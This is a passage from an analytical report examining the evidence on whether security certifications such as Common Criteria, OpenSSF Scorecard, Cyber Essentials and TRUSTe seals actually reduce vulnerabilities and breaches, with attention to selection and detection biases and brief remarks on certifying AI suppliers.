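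In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tested whether products at higher certification levels have fewer known vulnerabilities. They collected all 5,356 certificates on the scheme's website, 1,631 of which were still active. Their software compared each certified product's vendor, name and version with entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. When they checked the matches for a sample of 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

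The researchers found at least one published vulnerability for 362 certificates, or 7%. Only 13% of certificates matched any product listed in the database, so for most of the other 93%, a count of zero means only that the researchers found no listing, not that the product was sound. The database covers smartcards so poorly that the researchers left them out of the analysis of certification levels. Of the vulnerabilities they found, 59% became public after the product was certified.

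Janovsky and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between a product's assurance level and both the number and the average severity of its vulnerabilities. A correlation of −1 would mean that products at higher levels always had fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no relationship. They also calculated these correlations for several of the requirements that make up a level.

| Level or requirement | Correlation with number | Correlation with severity |
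|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Flaw remediation | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The overall level has practically no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities. Its relationship with severity is clearer but modest, with a correlation of −0.28 that accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. Harter and colleagues similarly found that more disciplined work has its clearest effect on the worst defects, though the two studies measured severity differently.

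The severity result could also reflect the type of product, which the researchers did not adjust for. Vendors may seek high levels mainly for small, specialised devices. Severity scores tend to be higher for flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, so a device with few connections could have lower scores whatever its level. The many uninformative zeros would pull the correlation between assurance level and number of vulnerabilities towards zero, so that relationship may be stronger than the table suggests.

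The requirement for flaw remediation, which concerns how a vendor handles reported flaws, is the exception. Products that meet a higher standard on it have slightly more published vulnerabilities. This correlation is weak, and the researchers, who tested only for negative correlations, did not treat it as a finding. But one would expect it if vendors with a good reporting process publish flaws that others leave unrecorded.

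A certificate can also exclude the most exposed part of a product. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably did not test the network interface, where a buyer would expect an attack. An AI certificate could have a similar gap if its evaluation assumed that the training data were trustworthy or that nobody outside the company could reach the servers that hold the weights.

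Changes after certification are also a problem. The researchers examined 25 official updates to certified products that had developed vulnerabilities. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified. In several others, the vulnerabilities were held to lie outside the certified part of the product, for reasons given in a confidential report. A buyer also cannot learn much from an early withdrawal. Of 43 certificates valid for less than a year, only two were for products with a known vulnerability.

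Every product in the study was certified, so the correlations compare certification levels and cannot show whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones. The most common types of flaw were much the same as those other researchers found in open-source software.

### Scores for open-source projects

Most of the free software libraries behind AI systems will never have a Common Criteria certificate. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a cheaper form of grading with Scorecard, an automated tool that checks projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for 18 practices, such as having a second person review changes. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) explains that the tool scores each practice from 0 to 10 and then averages the scores, with more weight on practices whose absence is riskier. Nobody pays an assessor, and the tool applies the same rules to every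 project.

Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared these scores with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python software. Packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, contrary to what the researchers expected. Each extra point on the overall score was associated with about 0.5 more, a large difference when the typical package in the sample had about two.

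The overall score explained 4% of the variation in how many vulnerabilities people had reported in each package. Three models that used the individual practices explained 9% to 12%, and a fourth predicted worse than guessing the average. A buyer who knew only a package's score would therefore know very little about its number of reported vulnerabilities.

The sample explains part of this result. The researchers started with scores for almost a million packages but kept only those with at least one reported vulnerability, so the study cannot show whether good practices help a project avoid vulnerabilities altogether. The scores also describe a project's practices at one moment, whereas the vulnerabilities had accumulated over its whole life. A project that improved its practices after a bad year would have a high score and a long list of old vulnerabilities.

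### Why a well-run project may report more

A vulnerability enters a public database only if someone finds it, reports it and gets it recorded. Good practice can make each step more likely, and so increase the number of vulnerabilities recorded. Code review uncovers flaws, and a published security policy tells outsiders where to report them. A maintainer who takes reports seriously is also more likely to publish an advisory instead of fixing the flaw quietly. The same detection bias distorts comparisons of breaches.

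Popularity adds to the effect. The packages in the 2022 study averaged 72 million downloads a year, and an average of 427 other packages depended directly on each one. Popular projects attract more researchers and attackers, and they may also have more volunteers and company support to help them adopt good practices. Zahan and colleagues suggest this explanation but had no suitable data to adjust for it. *DCI* (2026), which proposes a new index of how far to trust open-source software, still cites their result and attributes it to popularity and scrutiny.

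Public records can miss most of a project's vulnerabilities. Zahan and colleagues cite a study of OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, in which researchers used five detection techniques and found 1,047 vulnerabilities, when the public record listed 11. When only about 1% of known flaws are recorded, a small change in how hard people look could affect the recorded count more than a large difference in how safe the code is.

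This makes a vulnerability count a poor measure for an AI certificate, at least on its own. A government that rewarded suppliers for low counts would give them a reason not to look for vulnerabilities. The databases also record flaws in particular versions of software, but a model with poisoned training data may have no faulty code to report.

### When the sign reverses

In a later study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) used a much larger sample of 146,951 npm projects, including many with no known vulnerability. They adjusted for popularity, size, age, contributors and number of dependencies (the outside packages a project uses). This time, higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. Among matched projects with similar characteristics, those with above-median scores had about 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities than the rest, compared with an average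 of 16.4 for all projects.

The two studies counted different things, so their opposite signs contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The 2022 study counted every vulnerability ever reported in a package, while the 2025 study counted vulnerabilities still open in the project or its dependencies. A well-run project could find more flaws over its lifetime but leave fewer unfixed, and so look worse in the first count and better in the second.

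However, the new result has a serious weakness, because some of the relationship is circular. One of Scorecard's checks is whether a project has open vulnerabilities, and the overall score appears to include it. A project with no vulnerabilities gets 10 on this check, and one with ten or more gets 0. Under Scorecard's weights, that difference alone would change the overall score by about 1.3 points for a project to which ten of the usual checks apply. This is a large shift, since about 90% of the projects scored 3.6 or less.

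The circularity may also explain why one of the estimates is so large. Zahan and Williams interpret a regression coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. But their model uses a logarithmic scale, so the coefficient means about 75% fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point, which is an implausibly large effect for a one-point improvement in practice.

Their results for individual practices are more informative, since the vulnerability check does not seem to be among them. Projects with active maintainers had fewer open vulnerabilities, as did those that protected their main code from unapproved changes. Projects that used code review had more, which again suggests that reviewers find flaws that others miss. Together the practices explained 38% of the variation in the number of open vulnerabilities, far more than in 2022.

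Better practices did not clearly lead to faster repairs. In the matched comparison, projects with higher scores took about 75 days longer to replace a dependency with a known vulnerability, where the average was nearly three years. The delay appeared mainly in smaller and older projects, while larger and newer ones with high scores were faster. Zahan and Williams suggest that extra procedures may burden small teams. They also note that their data come from a single point in time, so they cannot tell whether better practices came before the better results.

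Neither study could test release signing, the practice most relevant to model tampering. Signing lets users detect later alterations to a release, but Scorecard's check for it was inconclusive for more than 90% of the packages, so the researchers excluded it from both studies.

*AgOSS* (2026) shows that differences in project size can distort comparisons of vulnerability counts. It compares 55 open-source projects written specifically for agriculture with 11 for general use. The agricultural projects had a lower median Scorecard result (3.3, compared with 5.2) but fewer known vulnerabilities in their dependencies. They also had fewer dependencies, and the difference in vulnerabilities disappeared when measured per dependency. The two groups did not differ in the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The sample is small, but adjusting for the number of dependencies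 would also matter for AI suppliers, because a company that builds on hundreds of outside libraries will have a longer list of vulnerabilities than one that uses ten, whatever their certification levels.

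## Comparisons of breaches at certified and uncertified organisations

The best-known comparison comes from the UK, where officials often say that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without it. The scheme has two tiers, both based on the same five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. For the basic tier, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

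### The 92% figure

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency behind Cyber Essentials, published figures lower than 92% in its *Annual Review 2022* and *Annual Review 2023*. Its head gave the 92% figure in a May 2024 speech, quoted in The Cyber Scheme's *Cyber Essentials DOES work!*. Feryal Clark, then cyber security minister, cited it that October in her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, saying that the government had always believed in the scheme but "can now prove" that it works. The NCSC's brochure *Cyber Essentials* (2025) repeated the figure with a slightly different description of the firms concerned.

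| Year | Figure | Organisations described |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% less likely to need to claim | Certified small and medium-sized firms |
| 2023 | 80% fewer claims | Organisations with Cyber Essentials "in place" |
| 2024 | 92% less likely to claim | Certified organisations |
| 2025 | 92% less likely to claim | Companies with the Cyber Essentials controls in place |

The last description could refer to a much larger group, because many firms say they have all five controls but have never sought a certificate. The wording is probably just loose, but it shows how little the public knows about the comparison.

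Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, says the 80% figure is based on insurance claims from 2022 and compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same policy. The 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials* by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance. The officials who cite the 92% figure do not say what period it covers, how many claims it is based on, or whether it was adjusted for differences between the two groups.

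If all these figures are comparable, certified firms went from making 40% as many claims as other firms to making 8% as many, a fivefold drop in about two years. The certificate is unlikely to have become that much more effective, since Anne W notes that the basic controls have not changed. The insurer may have compared different groups, or there may have been so few claims that the figure changed by chance. Suppose two groups of equal size made 50 claims and 4 claims. The second group made 92% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 97%, which includes the earlier 80%. In that case, chance could explain the rise from 80% to 92%, but not why certified firms made so many fewer claims than other firms.

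### Insurance bundled with the certificate

Only certified organisations get the free policy, so the uncertified organisations in the comparison presumably bought their cover. People often buy insurance because they expect to need it. The uncertified group may therefore contain firms with an unusually high risk, while the certified group includes many that received cover without looking for it.

According to Pye Tait Consulting, the free policy is also limited to UK-based firms with a turnover below £20 million whose certificate covers the whole organisation. In its survey of certificate holders, 76% of firms with fewer than 10 staff had qualified and opted in, compared with 10% of those with 250 or more. If the insurer's uncertified customers were larger than these firms, they would probably have made more claims regardless of their security.

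Some firms that qualify also decline the policy. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a guide from the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, tells firms that they cannot claim on two policies and can opt out if they are happy with their existing cover. Firms that already had cyber insurance may have the most to lose, and if they opt out, their claims would go to other insurers. The free policy pays out at most £25,000, which one firm interviewed for the evaluation considered far too little to cover a total failure of its systems.

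The number of claims can also understate the number of incidents. A firm may not notice that its data was stolen, may forget that it has free cover, or may decide that a small loss is not worth claiming for. IASME requires policyholders to keep installing software updates, so a firm that stopped doing so could suffer a breach and have no valid claim.

However, insurance claims are in some ways better evidence than survey answers. A firm that makes a claim has to show a loss, and the insurer has a reason to check it. Certified firms may also be more likely than other firms to claim after an incident, because they may notice more of their incidents and their free policy includes a 24-hour helpline. In that case, the 92% figure would understate the difference in incidents.

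The size of the gap is also some evidence in the scheme's favour. If careless firms were five times as likely to suffer a breach as careful ones, as in the earlier example of selection, and certification had no effect, the gap would be at most 80%, even if every careful firm were certified and no careless firm was. To produce a 92% gap, careless firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to suffer a breach, so selection on care alone seems unlikely to explain it.

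Several moderate differences could together produce a gap this large, though. In the earlier example, selection left certified firms with about a third of the breach rate of the others. If certified firms were also half as exposed because they were smaller, and half as likely to claim after a given incident, they would make about 92% fewer claims even if certification prevented nothing. The last two factors are invented, but nobody outside the insurer can rule them out without its data.

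An insurer with these records could reasonably charge certified customers less, since it only needs to predict claims. Clark's conclusion that the scheme works, and that more firms should therefore adopt it, requires evidence that certification itself prevents incidents. The controls probably prevent some incidents among small firms, but the size of the reduction is unknown and could be well below 92%.

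The government cannot check this with its own records. The technology minister Narayan (2025) was asked in a parliamentary question how many organisations that reported cyber incidents already had the certificate. He replied that the government knows which organisations are certified but does not hold data on whether they reported an incident. He then cited the 92% figure as grounds for confidence in the controls.

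The insurer could make its comparison much more informative by publishing the number of policies and claims in each group, broken down by year, turnover, sector and type of cover. It could also compare newly certified firms with customers that certified a year or two later. Both groups chose to certify, so they should be more alike than certified and uncertified firms are, though a firm might still have certified because of a recent attack.

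### What the impact evaluation measured

Clark presented the 92% figure alongside the impact evaluation, but the evaluation is separate evidence and did not measure successful attacks. Pye Tait Consulting says such attacks may be too rare to compare and that organisations may be reluctant to disclose them. The evaluators considered surveying organisations before and after certification, but this would have taken at least a year, so they compared users of the scheme with organisations that had never been in it.

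The evaluators received answers from 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Certification bodies forwarded the survey to their own clients, so nobody knows how many organisations received it, and satisfied clients may have been more likely to reply. For the comparison group, interviewers telephoned a random sample of organisations stratified by size and nation, and 6% took part. The evaluators weighted this group to resemble the current and former certificate holders in size and location, but did not match the two groups in detail.

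Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 80% that the controls had helped to reduce their own risks. These percentages look similar to the insurance figures but aren't comparable with them, because they measure how many holders felt safer. The holders' actual risk may have fallen a great deal, a little or not at all.

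There is good reason to distrust what certified organisations say about their own understanding and confidence, because organisations that had never held the certificate reported similarly high levels of both. The evaluators attribute the uncertified organisations' answers to probable overconfidence, and certified organisations could be overconfident too. Certified organisations did worry more about becoming victims of an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7 for the others. Certification may have made them more aware of the danger, or worried organisations may be more likely to certify.

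Some evidence suggests that Cyber Essentials changes what firms do. About 30% of sole traders and small organisations told the NCSC that they had not implemented the controls before certification. One large company told the evaluators that the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. Examples like this are more persuasive than general statements of confidence because they describe a specific weakness that an attacker could have used. However, they do not show how common such discoveries are, and most users think they would have adopted the controls anyway.

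Clark said in her speech that organisations which require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents through them. The evaluation asked 315 users whether they had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, which is the question closest to what a government buyer wants to know. Of these users, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% said it was too hard to tell. Most buyers evidently do not keep the records they would need to judge.

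Certified firms also tend to take other security measures. In the evaluation, 26% of certificate holders also used ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, compared with 11% of firms that had never held Cyber Essentials. About three quarters of certificate holders had taken further steps beyond the five controls. Even in a well-matched comparison, some of the apparent benefit of Cyber Essentials could therefore come from these other measures.

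### Whether independent testing adds anything

Comparing the two tiers would be especially useful because they differ only in independent testing. It would help to show whether independent checks reduce breaches, which is also a question for CMMC Level 2, where some contractors assess themselves and others need an outside assessor. The published claims figures do not separate the tiers.

There are more than enough certificates for such a study, but the lack of breach records prevents it. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) counts 46,245 certificates issued between July 2025 and June 2026, of which 15,185 went on to Plus. If about 6% of firms in the basic tier suffered a breach each year, and someone recorded every breach in both tiers, a comparison of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate of about 5.3% in the Plus tier.

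Differences between the firms in each tier would still bias a simple comparison. Large organisations hold 15% of Plus certificates but 10% of basic ones, according to the NCSC brochure, and buyers may demand Plus from suppliers that handle more sensitive information. Both differences would tend to make Plus look less effective than it is. Firms that volunteer for testing may also be more confident of passing, which would make Plus look more effective than it is.

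There is reason to expect testing to find faults that a questionnaire misses. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer that held the basic certificate before moving to Plus, told Pye Tait Consulting that the outside assessment had uncovered faults that it could then fix. Only 1.1% of applicants fail the basic tier, so any difference between certified and uncertified firms must come mostly from who applies and what they fix beforehand. The low failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that the assessment is lax, since applicants can see the questions and correct problems before they submit their answers.

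The best-known outcome for Plus comes from St James's Place, a British pensions and investment company. It asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain the certificate and reports around 80% fewer security incidents. Its head of cyber security says in the NCSC brochure that this "directly correlates" with the controls. Because the company asked the whole network to certify, this result is less affected than the insurance figures by which firms choose to certify.

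However, the company compares its network only with the same network at an earlier date. It does not say how many incidents there were, over what period, or whether it introduced other protections at the same time. It may have made the request after an unusually bad period, in which case incidents would probably have fallen anyway. Businesses that could not meet the requirement may also have left the network, so their incidents would no longer be counted. If the businesses certified at different times, the company could test its claim by checking whether incidents fell first among those that certified first.

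The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or fewer than 1%, held a certificate under the scheme in early 2024. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a security think tank, told the publication that such low take-up makes it hard to know whether the scheme is value for money. Low take-up also makes it risky to generalise from certified firms to uncertified ones.

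### A seal that marked less trustworthy websites

Certification can also be associated with worse outcomes. The clearest case is TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman examined about half a million of the most visited websites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

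| | Sites rated | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were about 2.2 times as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The certified group included only 50 untrustworthy sites, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.8, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

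Edelman then adjusted for how much traffic a site received and whether its address ended in .com or .org. This reduced the estimated effect by roughly a fifth, but it was still statistically significant. A more serious objection is that TRUSTe's customers ran complicated sites, which have more features that can fail an automated test. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or email sign-up forms, the effect was about half as large as in the unadjusted comparison but still significant. The type of site therefore probably explains only part of the raw difference.

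SiteAdvisor's tests are a disputable measure of trustworthiness. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and did not prohibit a site from bundling advertising software or sending its users hundreds of emails a week, so a site could follow the rules and still fail the tests. Edelman replies that users treat the seal as a general sign of good practice and therefore care about the behaviour SiteAdvisor measured. He also cites an earlier study by LaRose and Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than uncertified sites' policies did. That result is harder to dispute because it concerns privacy policies, which the seal covers. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

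The TRUSTe result shows that adverse selection can happen in practice, but not that certified companies are more likely to be hacked, because neither study counted breaches. TRUSTe checked little, relying mainly on applicants' self-assessments and users' complaints. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The Better Business Bureau ran a rival seal, BBBOnline, for which it checked applicants more closely than TRUSTe did and required them to belong to a local branch. Three of BBBOnline's 287 sites were untrustworthy. If its members had been no better than other sites, about seven would have been expected, and three or fewer would occur about 7% of the time. The contrast with TRUSTe is suggestive, but the evidence that BBBOnline's members were better than average is weak. Edelman writes that their advantage persists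 among complex sites, but the coefficient in his table is negative, which would mean they did slightly worse, and it is not significant. The coefficient may be a misprint, or there may be too few untrustworthy sites for a stable estimate.

BBBOnline's careful vetting also limited how many companies it certified. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants. A government that wants thorough checks on tens of thousands of suppliers would face the same difficulty.

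TRUSTe's membership also appears to have become less trustworthy over time, as Edelman predicted. By his measure, none of its 28 members was untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, he had to judge past members by their current behaviour, so a site that was honest in 1999 and changed later would count as untrustworthy from the start, and a site that behaved badly and then improved would count as trustworthy throughout.

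### Hospitals and symbolic adoption

US hospitals are a better setting for studying breaches, because federal law requires them to report any breach of health records that affects 500 or more people, and the government publishes the reports. Researchers therefore do not have to rely on insurers, certifiers or hospitals' survey answers. Kwon and Johnson have studied compliance and attestation in this setting, and Angst and colleagues have studied the difference between symbolic and substantive adoption of security measures.

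A hospital adopts a measure symbolically if it does so to satisfy outsiders and leaves its daily work unchanged. For example, it might buy a system for monitoring access to patient records but never assign anyone to read the alerts. Adoption is substantive if staff use the system. The two kinds of adoption can look the same on paper.

This distinction affects how to read an average. Suppose that a control reduces breaches by 40% where staff use it and has no effect where they do not. If half of the certified hospitals adopt it substantively, the average reduction will be 20%. If a new rule then makes the certificate compulsory and the share of substantive adopters falls to a quarter, the average reduction will fall to 10%. The control still works as well as before where staff use it, so a small average reduction does not by itself show that a certificate's controls are ineffective.

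Evidence from hospitals would apply only partly to tiered certification. Hospitals attest to their own compliance, so attestation is closer to self-assessment than to third-party assessment. Compulsory reporting also does not remove detection bias, because a hospital can report only the breaches it notices.

### ISO 27001 and SOC 2

Technology companies most often show their customers two assurances, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. ISO 27001 certification requires an organisation to have a system for identifying and managing its security risks, and the organisation has considerable freedom to decide which parts of its business the certificate covers and which controls it needs. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls for security and related matters such as availability and privacy. Neither awards levels the way CMMC does.

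There doesn't seem to be a good public study for either of them that compares breaches at similar organisations with and without the assurance. Such a study would be difficult because the scope of certification varies so much. One company may certify its whole business and another only a single data centre, and a breach elsewhere in the second company would be little evidence of the certificate's effect.

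The Cyber Essentials evaluation surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five basic technical controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that a certificate for managing security does not guarantee the measures that stop common attacks. Some of these organisations may have had good reasons to use other protections, since large firms in particular sometimes cannot apply the five controls as written.

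Some researchers study share prices instead. They calculate whether a company's shares did better after it announced its certification than expected from the movement of the overall market. This can show whether investors welcomed the news, but it is a poor way to find out whether certification prevents breaches.

A certificate can increase a company's revenue without improving its security. In the Cyber Essentials evaluation, 69% of users believed certification had made them more competitive, and users reported that a third of their contracts from the past year required it. Investors who expect new contracts will pay more for a certified company's shares even if they think the risk of a breach is unchanged.

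A certificate could also be very effective at preventing breaches without visibly affecting a company's share price. For a company worth £1 billion with a 5% chance each year of a £10 million breach, a certificate that halved this chance would save an average of £250,000 a year, or 0.025% of the company's value. Ten years of savings would come to 0.25%, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day. Much of the harm from a breach also falls on customers, whose losses shareholders may never have to pay.

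### Low breach rates reported by certifiers

Companies that sell assessments also cite low breach rates among their own clients. HITRUST, a US organisation whose certificates are common in health care, is a prominent example. Even when accurate, these rates are weak evidence of whether certification helps, because they are not compared with rates at similar uncertified organisations over the same period, using the same definition of a breach.

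A breach rate of 1% among certified clients may not be comparable with the figure in the NCSC brochure, which states that over 40% of UK businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year. The 40% includes attempted attacks, such as fraudulent emails, while a certifier may count only confirmed breaches that clients have reported to it.

Breach rates also depend on the unit counted. A certifier may count breaches per certified system, while other sources count them per company. Suppose that 5% of companies suffer a breach each year, that each company has five equally exposed systems, and that a breach affects only one of them. If each company certifies one system, about 1% of certified systems will be breached each year. The certifier could then truthfully report that 99% of certified systems had no breach, even though certification made no difference.

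Clients may also have reasons not to tell the certifier about a breach, especially if they could lose the certificate. Those that leave the scheme after a serious incident may disappear from the figures. A certifier could reduce these problems by following every client for a fixed period, including those that leave, and checking their reports against public breach notices. It could then compare clients with applicants of similar size and sector that had not yet finished the process. The two groups would still differ in some ways, but all the organisations would have decided to seek the same certificate.

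## Studies of individual security controls

A certificate can reduce risk only if the controls it requires reduce risk. If certified firms turned out no safer than others, the controls might be useless, or assessors might be passing firms that lack them. Researchers cannot use certified firms' insurance claims to tell which explanation is right, so they have also studied the controls themselves.

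### Attacks that the Cyber Essentials controls would stop

The UK government's evaluation of Cyber Essentials reports that the five controls mitigate 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. The figure comes from a government-funded desk exercise at Lancaster University. For *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such, Vidler and colleagues picked 200 vulnerabilities at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014. They interviewed four small firms, modelled their networks on paper and, without attacking the networks, judged whether the controls would deal with each vulnerability.

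*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article on the same work by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports that 137 of the 200 vulnerabilities applied to at least one of the firms. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69%) and partly mitigated 40 (29%), and the 99% combines the two. But 38 of the 40 were only partly mitigated because the firm would have to wait for a vendor to release a patch, and an attacker could get in until then.

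Patching contributed to more of the mitigations than any other control. The method made this result likely, because the researchers started from a list of known flaws and assumed that firms install patches promptly and correctly. They also left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks. Woods and Seymour (*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, 2024) add that attackers do not choose vulnerabilities at random and that only about 5% are ever exploited. Stopping 69% of vulnerabilities could therefore stop far more or far fewer than 69% of attacks.

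*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) examined a security company's reports on 45 real breaches. The researchers drew each breach as a tree of events and marked where a control could have interrupted it. Firewalls and secure configuration would each have helped in 39 incidents, but patching in only 19. Together, the five Cyber Essentials controls were enough in 17 incidents when the researchers considered the whole first phase of the attack, and in 25 when they considered only its earliest steps. Most of the other incidents also needed measures outside the scheme, such as staff education or monitoring.

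Patching may look weaker here because of how the incidents were selected. If the security company's clients already patched well, the attacks that patching stopped would never have become incidents. The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight, as did the officials who chose the five controls. According to the NCSC, its predecessor investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of the five would have stopped them.

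### The Israeli survey

Gandal and colleagues examined whether having more controls reduces the number of incidents at Israeli firms. In 2020 and 2021, Israel's statistics bureau sent a compulsory survey to 2,500 private businesses with more than ten employees, and 81% replied. The survey left out finance, health, education and agriculture.

Some firms add controls only after an attack. To correct for this, the researchers treated full implementation of the government's 2017 guidance, which is more than 140 pages long, as a sign that a firm was already vigilant. Of the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, 384 said they had fully implemented it.

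| | Fully implemented the guidance | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of controls, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Had to handle an incident | 42% | 49% |

The method attributes the whole difference in incident rates to the difference in the number of controls. After adjustment for size, revenue, industry and use of online services, the firms that implemented the guidance had 1.24 more controls. The published estimates imply that their incident rate was about 5.8 percentage points lower. Dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives the estimated effect of 4.7 points per control.

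Gandal and colleagues also tested a package of six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption, and software that the manufacturer still supports. For large, high-revenue firms that sell online and use cloud services, they estimate that having all six lowers the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about 5.

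The 38-point effect is also not independent of the first estimate. Firms that implemented the guidance were 15 points more likely to have all six basic controls, and the 38-point effect is the same 5.8-point gap divided by that difference. The data cannot show whether the six basic controls, the other 14 or some mixture produced the gap, and the researchers draw no conclusions about particular controls.

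Dividing by such a small difference makes the result sensitive to the assumption that vigilant firms avoid incidents only through their controls. If vigilance also lowered the incident rate by 3 points in some other way, the effect of the six controls would fall from 38 points to about 18. There is some reason to doubt the assumption. Among firms that had all six controls, 47% of those that implemented the guidance had an incident, compared with 65% of those that did not. Gandal and colleagues attribute this difference to timing, since less vigilant firms may have added the controls only after an attack, but vigilance itself could also explain it.

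The estimate could also be too low. Some firms probably implemented the guidance because they had been attacked, which would hide part of the benefit. Gandal and colleagues consider their estimate conservative for this reason.

The survey also counted failed attacks that a firm's security team had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The study is therefore decent evidence that controls reduce the number of incidents firms have to handle, but much weaker evidence about serious breaches.

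### Insurers' rankings

Insurers and brokers can match firms' security controls with their claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compares customers' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and incident notices. For each control, the broker divides the probability of a claim or notice among firms without it by the probability among firms with it. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or notice.

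The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how far claims and notices would fall if every firm adopted the control. This makes the generous assumption that the control causes the whole difference.

| Control | Ratio | Firms that have it | Fall if all firms had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enforcement of secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Managed administrator privileges on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
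| Advanced security software on computers and servers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Security monitoring centre with alerts | 2.19 | 88% | 12% |
| Target of 7 days to patch high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Yearly phishing exercises | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |
| Target of 7 days to patch critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

Only 4% of firms lacked hardening, which Marsh McLennan presents as clearly the most effective control, and a firm without something so common is probably weak in other ways too. Even if the ratio for hardening were entirely causal, requiring it would change few firms. Requiring firms to manage administrator privileges would achieve much more, even though the ratio is about half as large, because most firms don't do it.

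The two patching results suggest that some of these ratios reflect how disciplined a firm is more than how well the control works. Patching critical flaws quickly should matter more than patching high-severity ones, which are less dangerous, but it has the lower ratio. This is probably because only very disciplined firms aim to patch high-severity flaws within a week. Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, so a firm that does everything well raises the ratio of every control it has.

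The results for multi-factor login are the most puzzling. Requiring it for remote access has a ratio of 1.25, but requiring it for administrator accounts or for the most sensitive data has a ratio of about 0.85, so firms that did so had more claims and notices. Firms that did all three had a ratio of 1.44. By contrast, Woods and Seymour cite a Microsoft study in which multi-factor login reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%. They suggest that firms lose much of this benefit when they introduce it unevenly, or that Marsh McLennan's large clients face attackers who can get around it.

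Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. Both authors list an affiliation with the insurer Coalition, which produced one of the studies. A firm's attack surface (the systems and services an attacker can reach) was the most consistent predictor of incidents, followed by how quickly the firm installs patches. Firms using software that its maker no longer supports were also at higher risk. In Coalition's own data, they were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

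Most of these results are correlations, which can be misleading. For example, among ransomware victims, 69% of firms with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. Multi-factor login doesn't help a firm restore its files, so the firms that had it were probably better prepared in general.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has it, and that rules requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first claim fits the evidence well, but the second goes beyond it. Few of the studies were designed to test cause and effect, and a rule might still help firms that have no version of the control.

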